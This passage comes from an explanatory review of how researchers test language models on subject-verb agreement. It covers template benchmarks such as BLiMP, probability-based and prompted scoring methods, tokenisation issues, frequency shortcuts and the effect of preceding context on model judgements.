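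The 50% for object relative clauses comes from a different mix of errors. The LSTM got only half of the sentences right when both nouns were plural, as in "the authors that the ministers like laugh". A preference for singular verbs can explain this result, but the nearest-noun rule can't. Marvin and Linzen found both this preference and attraction errors in the scores, and they note that young children also tend to default to the singular.

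A model that chose the singular in a third of the sentences, followed the nearest noun in another third, and guessed in the rest would score 83, 50, 17 and 50%, almost exactly what the LSTM scored. This doesn't prove that the LSTM worked that way, and other mixtures might fit too. But this mixture doesn't use the subject head, so the four scores give no reason to think that the LSTM used it in these sentences.

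The words inside the clause may add to the difficulty. In "the authors that the minister likes laugh", both "minister" and "likes" are singular, while the main verb must be plural. In a subject relative clause, the embedded verb has the same number as the main verb, as "love" does in "the officers that love the skater smile". The 2018 LSTM benefited little from this, scoring 5% and 30% in the two conditions with an attractor.

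People also did worse in some conditions than in others. Each human score in the table is based on about 84 judgments, so a score of 77% has a margin of error of roughly nine points. The drop from 96% to 77% is therefore large enough to interpret, but the difference between 77% and 80% is too small.

The same breakdown helps track a model through training. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* found that models almost always preferred "is" to "are" in some early phases and showed strong attraction in some later ones, while the average rose much more smoothly.

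### Agreement across and inside the clause

"The farmer that the parents love swims" contains two agreement relations, and the 2018 test uses both. "Swims" agrees with "farmer" across the relative clause, and "love" agrees with "parents" inside it. Each noun is the attractor for the other noun's verb.

The nearest noun before each verb is "parents", so the nearest-noun rule always gives the right form for the verb inside the clause. It gives the wrong form for the verb after the clause whenever the two nouns differ in number. Agreeing with the first noun does the reverse, so neither rule can pass both tests.

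The LSTM scored 84% inside the clause and 50% across it. People did better across the clause (85%) than inside it (78%). Marvin and Linzen concluded that a noun's distance from the verb matters most for the networks, while people are more likely to confuse two nouns that are both subjects. The 99% score on sentences like "the bankers knew the officer smiles" fits this account, since the correct noun also comes just before the verb in those sentences.

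Nearness can't fully explain the errors, though. Inside the clause, the LSTM did worst when both nouns were singular and there was no attractor. The researchers suggest that it had learned to expect a plural verb after several nouns, as in "the author and the minister like". The scores for clauses without "that" support this explanation. In "the author the security guard likes", two noun phrases stand side by side, and the LSTM chose the correct verb only about half the time when the second noun was singular, but more than 90% of the time when it was plural. The 71% average combines these two results, and much of it comes from a bias towards plural verbs.

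### What BLiMP kept and changed

The Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, or BLiMP, extended the template method to much more of English grammar. Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019), in *BLiMP*, created 67 sets of 1,000 pairs each. Six sets test subject-verb agreement, and two of those contain what the benchmark calls distractors:

- In one, the attractor belongs to a phrase with "of", as in "a sketch of lights doesn't appear", where the wrong form is "don't".
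- In the other, it is in a relative clause, as in "boys that aren't disturbing Natalie suffer", where the wrong form is "suffers".

BLiMP kept the minimal pairs and the comparison of whole sentences. Its vocabulary has over 3,000 items, compared with fewer than 200 in the 2018 templates, and its program samples from the possible sentences instead of listing them all. To check the generated pairs, 20 people each judged five pairs from every set. The majority agreed with the intended answer on 96.4% of the pairs, and the researchers dropped two sets that did not meet their standard.

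In Warstadt and colleagues' templates, the distractor always has the opposite number to the subject head, and this change matters most for reading the scores. The nearest-noun rule would score 0% instead of 50%, because there are no matching nouns to offset its mistakes. A 5-gram model scored 24% on the phrases with "of" and 22% on the relative clauses, far worse than guessing, and Warstadt and colleagues describe it as consistently misled by the attractor. The LSTM they tested, from Gulordava and colleagues, scored 76% and 63%, and individual people scored 81% and 86%.

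A model that makes the verb agree with the nearest noun is easier to spot in BLiMP than in a balanced average. A preference for singular or plural verbs is no easier to spot, because each set has a single score that combines singular and plural subjects. BLiMP also lacks sentences of the same length in which the noun between the subject and verb matches the subject in number. Its sentences without distractors, such as "the dress crumples", are much shorter, so a difference between the sets could come from length as well as from the attractor.

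### Templates compared with sentences from a corpus

The main advantage of templates is control. Researchers can cover rare constructions and give every condition the same number of sentences. With conditions balanced this way, the average score doesn't estimate how often a model goes wrong in ordinary text. If 5% of sentences had an attractor, as in the Wikipedia corpus of Linzen and colleagues, and accuracy in each condition stayed the same, the LSTM's average across a prepositional phrase would be about 89% instead of 57%. A different mix of sentences may explain part of the gap between the LSTM's template scores and the 81% that Gulordava and colleagues reported for real English sentences. Marvin and Linzen also thought that their sentences were probably harder.

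Small word lists are a more serious weakness. The 16,800 pairs from the prepositional template are far from independent tests, because they reuse the same few words. *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (2021) objects that such tests rely on a few hand-picked verbs. The choice of verb can matter. On simple agreement, the 2018 LSTM was right every time with "is" and "are" but only 60% of the time with "swims".

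BLiMP's larger vocabulary reduces this problem but does not remove it. White and Arase (2026) report in *FreqBLiMP* that the 20 most frequent words make up 14.3% of the nouns, verbs and adjectives in BLiMP's sentences. They regenerated all 67 sets with common words and again with very rare ones, which were typically about 160 times less frequent. With the rare words, overall accuracy fell by only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points across seven open models without chat training, and agreement accuracy held steady or improved. So recent models' good agreement scores on BLiMP do not seem to depend on its common words.

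Template sentences can also be odd. One from the 2018 set reads "the senators like to watch television shows and are twenty three years old". BLiMP has "Sam ran around some glaciers", and *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticises its templates for implausible meanings and too little variety in structure. Warstadt and colleagues argue that both sentences in a pair are equally implausible, so only the grammar can account for a difference in probability. Noji and Takamura say that the 2018 sentences are strictly grammatical, and that a model with a robust command of grammar should handle them as a person would.

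That defence works better for a model that passes than for one that fails, because a low score may come from the unfamiliar style of the text rather than a missing agreement rule. *Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs* (2020) found that capitalising the first word of the test sentences substantially raised its LSTM's accuracy on most of the 2018 templates, although capitalisation has nothing to do with agreement.

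Corpus sentences avoid most of this strangeness but reintroduce extraction errors. The Russian benchmark *RuBLiMP* (2024) automatically alters sentences from sources such as Wikipedia and Wikinews, which gives it varied words and structures. Experts checked 2,350 of its pairs, not all of which tested agreement, and found roughly one in twenty faulty. That error rate would hardly affect a comparison between a model at 57% and people at 85%, but it would matter a great deal for ranking two models that both score above 95%.

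## Scoring the model's choice

Once the test sentences are ready, a researcher has to decide which probabilities to compare and how to turn the comparisons into a score. The same model can pass a sentence under one method and fail it under another.

### One verb or the whole sentence

The most direct method is the comparison of "are" with "is" in the cabinet sentence. In general terms, if c is the prefix (the words before the verb), v₊ the correct form and v₋ the incorrect one, the model passes when

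P(v₊ | c) > P(v₋ | c).

Many papers state this test in terms of surprisal, S(w | c) = −log₂ P(w | c), which also helps predict how long people take to read a word. A word with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits. The more probable form always has the lower surprisal, so comparing surprisals gives the same result as comparing probabilities.

*Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* gives two conditions for using this method. The error must lie in a single word, and the words before it must contain everything needed to spot the error. "There are keys on the table" breaks the second condition, because the noun comes after the verb. For such sentences, researchers can compare the probabilities of the two whole sentences instead. A left-to-right model's log-probability for a sentence is the sum over its words:

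log P(w₁ … w_N) = Σ log P(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁).

The two sentences share a prefix, so its terms cancel. If r is the rest of the sentence after the verb, the difference between them is

[log P(v₊ | c) − log P(v₋ | c)] + [log P(r | c, v₊) − log P(r | c, v₋)].

Comparing whole sentences takes into account both the probability of each verb form and the probability of the words that follow it. The following words can reverse the result of comparing the verbs alone. Suppose a model gives "are" a probability of 0.02 and "is" 0.03 after "the keys to the cabinet". It then gives "on the table" a probability of 0.004 after "are" and 0.002 after "is". The model fails the verb comparison but passes the whole-sentence comparison, because the product of the two probabilities is 0.00008 for "are" and 0.00006 for "is".

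Scoring the whole sentence is sometimes fairer than scoring the verb alone. *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* points out that "the officer" can continue as "the officer experiences joy" or as "the officer experience is overwhelming", so a high probability for "experience" is not necessarily an agreement error. Comparing "the officer experiences joy" with "the officer experience joy" removes most of the doubt, since "joy" rarely follows the noun "experience".

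In other sentences, the words after the verb make the test too easy. "Themselves" is improbable after "the lawyers near the judge sees", so a model that prefers the wrong verb could still assign the correct sentence a higher probability overall. When the words before the verb determine its number, comparing the probabilities of the two verb forms alone is usually a cleaner test.

A third method keeps the verb and changes the prefix:

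P(are | the keys to the cabinet) > P(are | the key to the cabinet).

*Evaluating the cross-lingual syntactic capabilities of language models* calls this the two-prefix method. It compares the probability of the same verb after two prefixes, so the verb's overall frequency cannot decide the result. But suppose the probability of "are" rises from 0.01 after "key" to 0.02 after "keys", while "is" stays at 0.05. The model passes, although it would still choose "is" both times. The method shows that the subject's number affects the verb's probability, but not that the effect is large enough to produce the right form.

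All three methods also work with more than two forms. In *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models on Georgian Case Alignment* (2026), a model has to rate the correct noun form above two incorrect ones, so random guessing would score 33% instead of 50%.

### Scoring masked models

For a masked model such as BERT, the verb comparison uses the words on both sides of the gap:

P(v₊ | c, r) > P(v₋ | c, r).

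This works if each form is a single token and the words after the gap don't reveal the verb's number.

Whole sentences are harder, because a masked model doesn't predict words in order and its probabilities can't simply be multiplied together. *Masked Language Model Scoring* (2019) proposes a substitute, the pseudo-log-likelihood. The researcher hides each token in turn, records the log-probability of the right token given all the others, and adds up the results:

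PLL(W) = Σ log P(wₜ | all other tokens in W).

The pseudo-log-likelihood of a sentence is the sum of each word's log-probability when that word is hidden. This total can rank two sentences, but it isn't the log-probability of either. It can also count an agreement error more than once. In "the keys to the cabinet is on the table", the verb gets a low score, and "keys" may too, because "is" remains visible when "keys" is hidden. The pseudo-log-likelihood can therefore rank two sentences differently from a comparison of only the verb forms in the gap.

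Kauf and Ivanova (2023), in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, found that the method inflates the scores of words that the model splits into several tokens. It hides only one token at a time, so the word's other tokens make the hidden one easier to predict. Their correction also hides the tokens of the same word that come after the one being scored. The choice between the two versions affected results even on BLiMP, whose sentences are closely matched.

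### Verbs split into several tokens

Split words cause trouble for left-to-right models too. In the models that *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* tested, "admire" is one token and "admires" is two. The log-probability of "admires" is then a sum:

log P(admires | c) = log P(t₁ | c) + log P(t₂ | c, t₁),

where t₁ and t₂ are the two pieces. A log-probability is never above zero, so each extra piece can only lower the total. Some researchers correct for this by dividing the sum by the number of tokens.

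Dividing each verb's summed log probability by its number of pieces can reverse the result. Suppose "admire" is a single piece with a probability of 0.02, and the two pieces of "admires" have probabilities of 0.01 and 0.4. Their product is 0.004, so "admire" is five times as probable. In natural logarithms, "admire" scores −3.91 and "admires" −5.52. Dividing −5.52 by two gives −2.76, which is higher than the score for "admire".

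*Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* tried both methods and found that averaging overcorrected for length. After the early stages of training, the average always favoured the two-token singular form, so a model scored this way would get every singular subject right and every plural subject wrong. The sum is the better choice because it is the probability the model assigns to the token sequence.

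The sum may still favour "admire", both because of the split and because "admire" was about nine times as frequent as "admires" in the models' training text. Early in training, the models also preferred the more frequent plural form of verbs whose two forms are each a single token. They generally reached the later stages of learning later in training for split verbs.

The sum can still be slightly wrong, because in many models a token includes the space before a word but not the space after it. The token for "laugh" could also be the start of a longer word, such as "laughter", and its probability covers both. *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound* (2024) proves that word probabilities computed this way can add up to more than 1. Pimentel and Meister (2024), in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word*, derive the correct calculation and show that many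 recent linguistic studies had made this mistake. For two verb forms after the same prefix, the correction is to multiply each form's probability by the probability that the word ends there. *On the Proper Treatment of Tokenization in Psycholinguistics* (2024) recommends converting token probabilities into character probabilities, so that the way a model splits words no longer matters.

Agreement researchers often avoid having to score verbs that the tokeniser splits by using only verbs whose singular and plural forms are each a single token. All 180 verb pairs in *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* are of this kind. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) excludes split verbs because scoring large numbers of them takes too much computation, and it also excludes forms that are likely to be nouns. These exclusions make the scores cleaner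 but narrow the test. *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation* started with 3,562 verbs and could use between 980 and 1,265 of them, depending on the model. Tokenisers tend to split rarer words, so the remaining verbs are probably easier.

### Getting both versions right

The stricter score in *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* requires a model to choose the right verb after both "the farmer near the clerks" and "the farmers near the clerk". Suppose a model ignores the subject and chooses the singular verb at random with probability s. It is right after the first phrase with probability s and after the second with probability 1 − s, so it passes the item with probability s(1 − s).

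| Rule | s | Average of the two comparisons | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess evenly | 0.5 | 50% | 25% |
| Usually singular | 0.8 | 50% | 16% |
| Always singular | 1 | 50% | 0% |

The stricter score falls as the bias towards one form grows, so a score below 25% doesn't mean that a model does worse than a rule that ignores the subject.

Good models also score lower under the stricter criterion. A model that gets 90% of each version right passes both on 80% to 90% of items, depending on how much its errors overlap, and on 81% if the errors are independent. The 2018 LSTM scored 8% and 33% on prepositional phrases with an attractor, so it could have passed at most 8% of paired items. Papers that use different criteria can therefore report very different scores for the same behaviour.

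### Any verb, or the verbs a model is likely to use

So far, researchers have chosen the verb for each test sentence. *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation* argues that this mixes up two questions. One is whether the model can inflect any verb correctly in a given sentence, which the paper calls systematicity. The other is whether the verbs the model is likely to produce there will be correctly inflected, which it calls likely behaviour.

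The paper proposes a score for each. Let L be a large list of verbs, with correct form v₊ and incorrect form v₋ for each verb. The equally weighted score (EW) is the share of verbs for which the model prefers the correct form:

EW = (1/|L|) Σ 1[P(v₊ | c) > P(v₋ | c)],

where 1[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The model-weighted score (MW) is the share of probability on correct forms:

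MW = Σ P(v₊ | c) / Σ [P(v₊ | c) + P(v₋ | c)].

Both scores average over all the prefixes in the test. MW is the chance that a verb form sampled from the model is correct, given that it is one of the forms on the list.

An example with invented probabilities after "the keys to the cabinet" shows how far the scores can diverge:

| Verb | Correct form | Incorrect form | Prefers the correct form? |
|---|---|---|---|
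| be | are, 0.3000 | is, 0.0600 | yes |
| seem | seem, 0.0040 | seems, 0.0060 | no |
| belong | belong, 0.0030 | belongs, 0.0050 | no |
| vanish | vanish, 0.0001 | vanishes, 0.0002 | no |
| Total | 0.3071 | 0.0712 | 1 of 4 |

EW is 1/4, or 25%. MW is 0.3071 / 0.3783, or 81%. This model would usually write a correct verb because it would usually write "are", but it has no general command of agreement here. Swapping the two numbers in every pair would raise EW to 75% and lower MW to 19%. A test that used only "is" and "are" would score the original model at 100% and the swapped one at 0%.

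The researchers applied both scores to four models from 2018 and 2019, using the templates from *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation* and BLiMP. The table gives their results for the largest GPT-2 and a large version of BERT. "Usual" is the score with the templates' own verbs.

| Construction | BERT: usual | BERT: EW | BERT: MW | GPT-2: usual | GPT-2: EW | GPT-2: MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 100% | 94% | 99% | 100% | 86% | 90% |
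| In a clause after "knew", "said" or "thought" | 89% | 67% | 92% | 89% | 65% | 96% |
| Across a prepositional phrase | 93% | 83% | 91% | 96% | 76% | 84% |
| Across a subject relative clause | 84% | 84% | 87% | 97% | 77% | 82% |
| Across an object relative clause | 91% | 88% | 91% | 99% | 89% | 95% |
| BLiMP | 90% | 73% | 81% | 91% | 75% | 82% |

EW was almost always below the usual score, so the hand-picked verbs had made the models look more systematic than they were. The models did worst on verbs to which they assigned low probability in the sentence, with scores up to 40% lower. For agreement across object relative clauses, BERT's EW was above 94% on the verbs that made up the top 90% of its probability and below 80% on the most improbable ones.

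The hand-picked verbs can also make a model look worse. For "the senators that the skater ___ are young", the template's verbs are "like", "hate" and "love", and BERT incorrectly gave "like" a higher probability than "likes". But its most probable verb was "meets", at 0.20, compared with 0.048 for "meet". It also gave the correct forms "encounters" and "sees" higher probabilities than "encounter" and "see".

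EW counts right and wrong choices while MW adds up probabilities, so the gap between them is not a number of errors. BERT and GPT-2 also had different verb lists, so the table can't be used to rank them. Some low EW scores may also reflect ambiguity. "The bankers knew the officer ___" could continue with a noun, as in "the officer plan", which may partly explain why both models did so badly on this construction. This ambiguity can't explain GPT-2's drop across relative clauses, because a noun can't normally follow there.

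MW is better for predicting how often a model will write an agreement error, while EW is better for deciding whether it has learned a rule that covers any verb. Studies of models' internal workings have since adopted pooling. *Beyond Patching* (2026), for example, adds up the probabilities of about 1,100 singular and plural pairs instead of comparing "is" with "are".

### Asking the model for a judgement

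Users of chat models often ask the model whether a sentence is grammatical instead. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, explain the difference with the cabinet sentence. A researcher can compare the probabilities of "is" and "are" directly after "the keys to the cabinet". They can also quote those words in a question, ask which word is most likely to come next, and compare the probabilities of "is" and "are" as answers. The question tests both whether the model's predictions are right and whether it can report them.

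Hu and Levy compared the two approaches on six models, three from Google's Flan-T5 family and three from OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series. The grammar part used 735 minimal pairs, covering agreement and other rules. In one version, they gave the model a single sentence and asked for "yes" or "no". In another, they gave it both sentences and asked for the number of the better one. They averaged over both orders, so that a preference for "1" or "2" could not raise the score.

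Direct probabilities gave the best results in nearly every comparison. Models that scored above chance on prompts did better when the prompt included both sentences. The less a prompt resembled next-word prediction, the less its results matched the direct ones. Hu and Levy concluded that failing on a prompt does not prove that a model lacks a grammatical rule. They tested only three kinds of prompt, gave no worked examples and included no chat models, so the gap between direct and prompted results may be a different size in current systems.

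Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, drew much more negative conclusions from prompts. They asked two GPT-3 models and ChatGPT, "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" They tested 80 sentences covering eight phenomena, including agreement with an attractor, and asked about each sentence ten times. The models were right 59%, 56% and 57% of the time. They answered "yes" in 75% of cases and often changed their answer when asked the same question again. On ungrammatical sentences, no model did better than chance overall, and the three models together did better than chance only on agreement with an attractor.

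In *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) re-examined the same material. They wrote a matched partner for each of the 80 sentences and compared the probabilities that the two GPT-3 models gave to the sentences in each pair. Accuracy was at or near 100% on every phenomenon except clauses nested inside clauses, on which people scored only 47%. They also repeated the questioning with the human participants' exact instructions, which were to answer "C" for correct or "N" for not correct. The two GPT-3 models stayed near chance, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did better than people.

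Critics of this reply objected that people can judge a single sentence without comparing it to a matched one. They found that even the best cut-off on the sentence probabilities sorted only about 60% of the sentences correctly. They also noted that the sentences had been online before the newer models were tested.

The objection about single sentences is right about the task, but it is weak evidence against grammatical knowledge. Sentence probability also depends on length and word choice, so a long grammatical sentence can easily be less probable than a short ungrammatical one. *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation* had already explained in 2018 that no probability cut-off could work for all sentences. Comparing a matched pair removes most of the differences in length and word choice. The GPT-3 models preferred correct sentences in pairs but were poor at answering questions about grammar, and these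 two results are compatible.

Later work supports treating prompted judgements as a separate measure. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) finds that judgement prompts hide more of what smaller models can do than of what larger ones can. *Explain-then-Process* (2025) reports that models asked for a judgement typically begin by paraphrasing the sentence, which often obscures the feature being tested. Explaining the relevant rule first improved their judgements.

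Bias towards one answer also persists. *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models* reports that 16 models with public weights often showed it on factual questions. Huang (2026), in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*, studied moral questions and attributes the bias to how the question is asked. Neither paper tested agreement, but a yes-no grammar test is open to the same bias.

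### When the probabilities are not available

Hu and Levy couldn't include ChatGPT or GPT-4 because OpenAI did not provide token probabilities for its chat models. Shortly before their paper was accepted, the company also restricted access to token probabilities for one of its other models. Hu and Levy recommend using models with open access to these probabilities. For studies of a particular closed model, there are two substitutes for token probabilities.

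The researcher can show the model both sentences and ask which is better, then ask again with the order reversed. An item counts as correct only if the model picks the correct sentence both times. This works like the both-versions criterion, since guessing scores 25% and always choosing the first sentence scores zero. If only yes-no questions are possible, the researcher should report the scores for grammatical and ungrammatical sentences separately, because a model that always answers "yes" gets 100% on the grammatical sentences and 0% on the ungrammatical ones.

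The researcher can also sample many continuations of "the keys to the cabinet" and count how many of the verbs that show number are correct. This estimates something close to the model-weighted score (MW) without prompting the model for a judgement. With 100 usable continuations and 90 correct, the margin of error is about six percentage points. Sampling can't replace the equally weighted score (EW), because a verb like "vanish" might not appear once in a thousand continuations.

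## Ruling out frequency and word-specific shortcuts

A model can choose the right verb without using the number of the subject's head noun. For example, a model that always prefers "is" to "are" will choose correctly after "the key to the cabinets". Each such shortcut needs its own control.

| Shortcut | A sentence it gets right | Control | Sign that a model uses the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the commoner verb form | the key to the cabinets is | Test the same verb with singular and plural subjects | High accuracy for one number, low for the other |
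| Remember which nouns and verbs occur together | the dogs near the tree bark | Use pairs that never occurred together in training, or an invented noun | Accuracy falls on the new pairs |
| Choose the noun that makes sense with the verb | the senators near the fence vote | Use nonce sentences | Accuracy falls when the sentence makes no sense |
| Agree with the last noun | the keys to the cabinets are | Make the last noun an attractor | Accuracy falls towards 0% |

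The controls work best together. A model can get a nonce sentence right by making the verb agree with the nearest noun if there is no attractor, and memory can still help it with an attractor sentence made of familiar words.

### How the shortcuts come and go during training

James Michaelov and Catherine Arnett, in *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, tracked two of these shortcuts through the training of the PolyPythia models, left-to-right transformers with 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each size comes in ten versions, with different random starting values and different orderings of the training text. The developers saved copies of every version at many points in training, so researchers can run the same test on each copy.

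Some test sentences had nothing between the subject and verb ("the athlete knows"), and others had a prepositional phrase ("the athlete near the bikes knows"). Michaelov and Arnett scored each combination of singular and plural separately, and separated "is" and "are" from other verbs.

At first, the models almost always gave "is", the more frequent word, a higher probability than "are", whatever the subject. Between about steps 128 and 512 of training, they began to match the verb to the noun just before it. Accuracy rose sharply on plural subjects when the last noun was also plural, but stayed low on plural subjects with a singular attractor. It fell sharply on singular subjects with a plural attractor, which the models had been getting right. After that, accuracy improved in every condition until the end of training.

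Most of this doesn't show up in the average score. On the sentences with a phrase, always choosing "is" and agreeing with the last noun both average 50%, so a model could switch completely from one shortcut to the other without changing its average. With the simple sentences included, the switch would raise the average only from 50% to 67%. The measured average over all conditions changed little, and sometimes dropped, until steps 256 to 512. It then rose, faster in the larger models than in the smaller ones.

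Other verbs went through the same phases with singular and plural reversed, because their plural form ("admire") is more frequent. However, the early preference for "stimulate" over "stimulates" was much weaker than for other verbs, and the smaller models were less stable overall.

Michaelov and Arnett connect the phases to an earlier finding that transformers first learn how frequent single tokens are, then pairs, then longer sequences. A model can match a one-token verb to the last noun using only the previous token. When the tokeniser splits "admires", the model adds the final piece after "admire", so the noun is two tokens back. This could explain why the phases came later for split verbs. It is unclear whether the models relied on short word sequences or had a more general ability to use longer contexts. The analysis was exploratory and covered only English sentences with prepositional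 phrases, so the order of the phases needs confirming elsewhere.

### Verb frequency in BERT

Fully trained models can also be sensitive to frequency. In *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers*, Wei, Garrette and colleagues (2021) trained BERT from scratch on Wikipedia, so they knew exactly how often each word occurred in the training data. They tested it on the Wikipedia sentences of Linzen and colleagues and on their own nonce sentences, which they made by removing the subject noun and the verb from 56 real sentences and filling the gaps with every combination of 200 nouns and 336 verbs. They rejected sentences with other clues to the verb's number.

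They then separated noun-verb pairs that had occurred together in a training sentence from pairs that never had. The table gives error rates for BERT and for two simple methods, one that always picks the more common verb form and one that picks the more frequent noun-verb pair.

| Method | Real sentences, seen pair | Real sentences, unseen pair | Nonce sentences, seen pair | Nonce sentences, unseen pair |
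|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commoner verb form | 39.1% | 39.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Remembered pairs | 22.9% | 50.0% | 41.2% | 50.0% |
| BERT | 3.3% | 8.8% | 15.6% | 17.6% |

A method that depends on remembered pairs would perform at chance on new ones. In nonce sentences, BERT's error rate was only two percentage points higher on new pairs, so remembered pairs can explain very little of its success on those sentences.

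The frequency of the verb forms mattered far more. On nonce sentences, BERT's error rate was 2.2% when the correct form was at least 16 times as frequent as the incorrect one, and 62.5% when the reverse was true. Such imbalances are easy to find. For example, "combat", which is also a common noun, occurred 102 times as often as "combats".

Rare verbs may differ from common ones in other ways, so these figures alone don't show that frequency caused the errors. To test this, Wei and colleagues removed every sentence containing any of 60 chosen verbs from the training text, put back a set number, and trained a new BERT each time. In one series, the singular and plural forms of each verb occurred equally often, from once to 10,000 times. Errors fell steadily as the verbs became more frequent. In another series, one form always occurred 100 times (or always 1,000 times) while the frequency of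 the other form varied. Errors on the fixed form rose as the other form became more frequent, even though BERT had seen the fixed form equally often each time.

According to Wei and colleagues, Chaves and Richter had already found that BERT's accuracy on number agreement varied across the seven verbs they tested (*Look at that! BERT can be easily distracted from paying attention to morphosyntax*, 2021). Seven verbs are too few to show why some are harder than others, but the retraining experiments show that frequency is one cause.

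### Familiar words near the verb

Lasri and colleagues found that BERT performed close to chance on nonce sentences with attractors. They also tested which words it depended on by taking real Wikipedia sentences and replacing the word at one position at a time with a random word of the same category. Without an attractor, no single replacement lowered accuracy much. With an attractor, accuracy could fall considerably when they replaced the tested verb or a word close to it. For example, in "the mouse that the cats chase runs", "chase" is close to the tested verb "runs" but doesn't affect the form of "runs".

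Replacing the subject head had little effect on BERT's performance. If BERT had relied on memorized subject-verb pairs, the replacement should have lowered performance by breaking those pairs. The results suggest that BERT relied more on familiar word sequences just before the verb.

The near-chance scores are not directly comparable with the much lower error rate of 17% that Wei and colleagues found on nonce sentences. Wei and colleagues replaced only the subject and the verb, so the words in between still came from a real sentence. Lasri and colleagues replaced those words too and made every intervening noun an attractor.

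Some of their sentences were also harder than intended. In "the prisons insist the surprise happens", a reader may at first take "the surprise" as the object of "insist". BERT did poorly on this construction but well once the researchers added "that", which removes the ambiguity. One of their printed samples, "the decrees the cage examine happen", has an agreement error inside the clause, where "examine" should be "examines", so faulty test sentences may explain part of BERT's difficulty with that construction.

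Newer models depend much less on familiar combinations. White and Arase rebuilt BLiMP with very rare words. In their version, 86.3% of word pairs, such as a verb and its object, never occur in a large corpus of American English, compared with 9.3% in the original. Average accuracy over all of BLiMP's constructions fell only from 79.7% to 76.0%. For agreement across a relative clause with an attractor, accuracy was 65.5% with common words and 9.1 points higher with very rare ones. White and Arase suggest that common words bring misleading cues. For instance, "the man bags" can be read as a noun phrase.

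However, words that are rare in English may still appear many times in a model's training data. A typical word in the rarest version of the test occurs about seven times in 100 million words of English, so it would appear about 70,000 times in a trillion words of training data. Wei and colleagues estimate that BERT needs only 10 to 100 examples of a verb to learn whether it is singular or plural. The test shows that unfamiliar combinations of words do little harm, but it is weaker evidence about words that hardly appear in a model's training data.

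Word pairs may even help a model learn that verbs agree with their subjects. Hobbs and McCoy (2026), in *Collocational bootstrapping*, trained small transformers on artificial sentences in which all the nouns had the same number, so agreeing with the subject and agreeing with the last noun always gave the same verb form. The only clue to the right rule was that each verb occurred more often with some subjects than with others. The probability of a verb's r-th most common subject was proportional to 1/r^α. With α = 0, all 30 permitted subjects were equally likely, while with α = 1.4, the most common one had a probability of about 40%.

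They tested the models on sentences that combined both difficulties, a noun-verb pair absent from training and two attractors.

- When α was low, the models failed on sentences with attractors, because nothing in training had singled out the subject.
- When α was high, they handled attractors with familiar pairs but did badly on new pairs, which suggests that they had memorised the old ones.
- At about 1.4, accuracy was nearly perfect even on the combined test.

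Hobbs and McCoy estimated α at 1.43 in speech addressed to children. They warn against reading much into the match, because their sentences were much simpler than real speech. But their result shows that a model can use word pairs to learn a rule that also works for other pairs.

### Teaching a model a new noun

Testing models on unseen noun-verb pairs doesn't fully rule out memorisation. Even if "isometry" never occurred with "performs", it did occur with "is", "this" and many other singular words, as did similar nouns. In *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence*, Zach Studdiford and Kanishka Misra therefore taught models a noun the models had never seen.

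The researchers used the 2-billion and 4-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, which accept images as well as text, and added two new tokens, "wug" and "wugs". The models processed each token as a single unit, so they couldn't use the "-s" to identify the plural. The researchers trained only the two tokens' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent them inside the model, and left the rest of each model unchanged. The training could therefore connect the new words to what the models had already learned about grammatical number, but it could not teach them agreement.

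In one version, the models learned the words from text that showed whether they were singular or plural, such as "several wugs". In the other, they learned the words from captioned pictures of one or two imaginary creatures. The captions differed only in the new word ("look at the wug", "look at the wugs"), so only the pictures showed which word was plural. Each word had 15 training examples, and the researchers repeated the training 50 times from different starting values.

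They then tested the words as subjects in sentences with zero to three attractors. Both models scored above chance at every number of attractors, whether they had learned the words from text or from pictures. Both did worse than with real nouns, and accuracy fell as attractors were added. The smaller model's overall accuracy after learning from pictures was 74.4%, compared with 67.4% with a different creature and 69.5% with plain pink blobs.

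The models can't have relied on remembered noun-verb pairs, because they had never seen either word with the verbs in the test. In the picture version, the text they had seen gave no clue to either word's number. To choose correctly, a model had to connect the new word with what it already represented about singular and plural nouns in general. Consistent with this, the embedding of "wug" moved towards the region where the model represents real singular nouns, and the embedding of "wugs" moved towards the region for plural ones.

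The nearest-noun rule can't explain the scores on sentences with attractors either. But the subject was always the first noun, so a model that made the verb agree with the first noun would pass every item. The study gives good evidence that these models have a general category of number, but weaker evidence that they find the subject by its place in the sentence's structure. It also covers only two related models and one language.

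### How the preceding text changes the result

Most agreement tests present each sentence on its own, but in ordinary use sentences follow other text. In *Language model acceptability judgements are not always robust to context*, Sinha, Gauthier and colleagues (2022) put up to about 1,000 tokens of other sentences before each minimal pair. They tested GPT-2 and five models from Meta's OPT family, with up to 6.7 billion parameters, on BLiMP and a second set of grammatical tests. Their figures are averages over many constructions, and agreement is only one of them.

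Unrelated text from Wikipedia made no significant difference to BLiMP accuracy. Grammatical sentences from the same test raised accuracy by up to 20 percentage points. Ungrammatical sentences from the same test lowered it by more than 70 points in the largest model, to far below chance. Ungrammatical sentences that broke other rules had a smaller effect, of up to 20 points.

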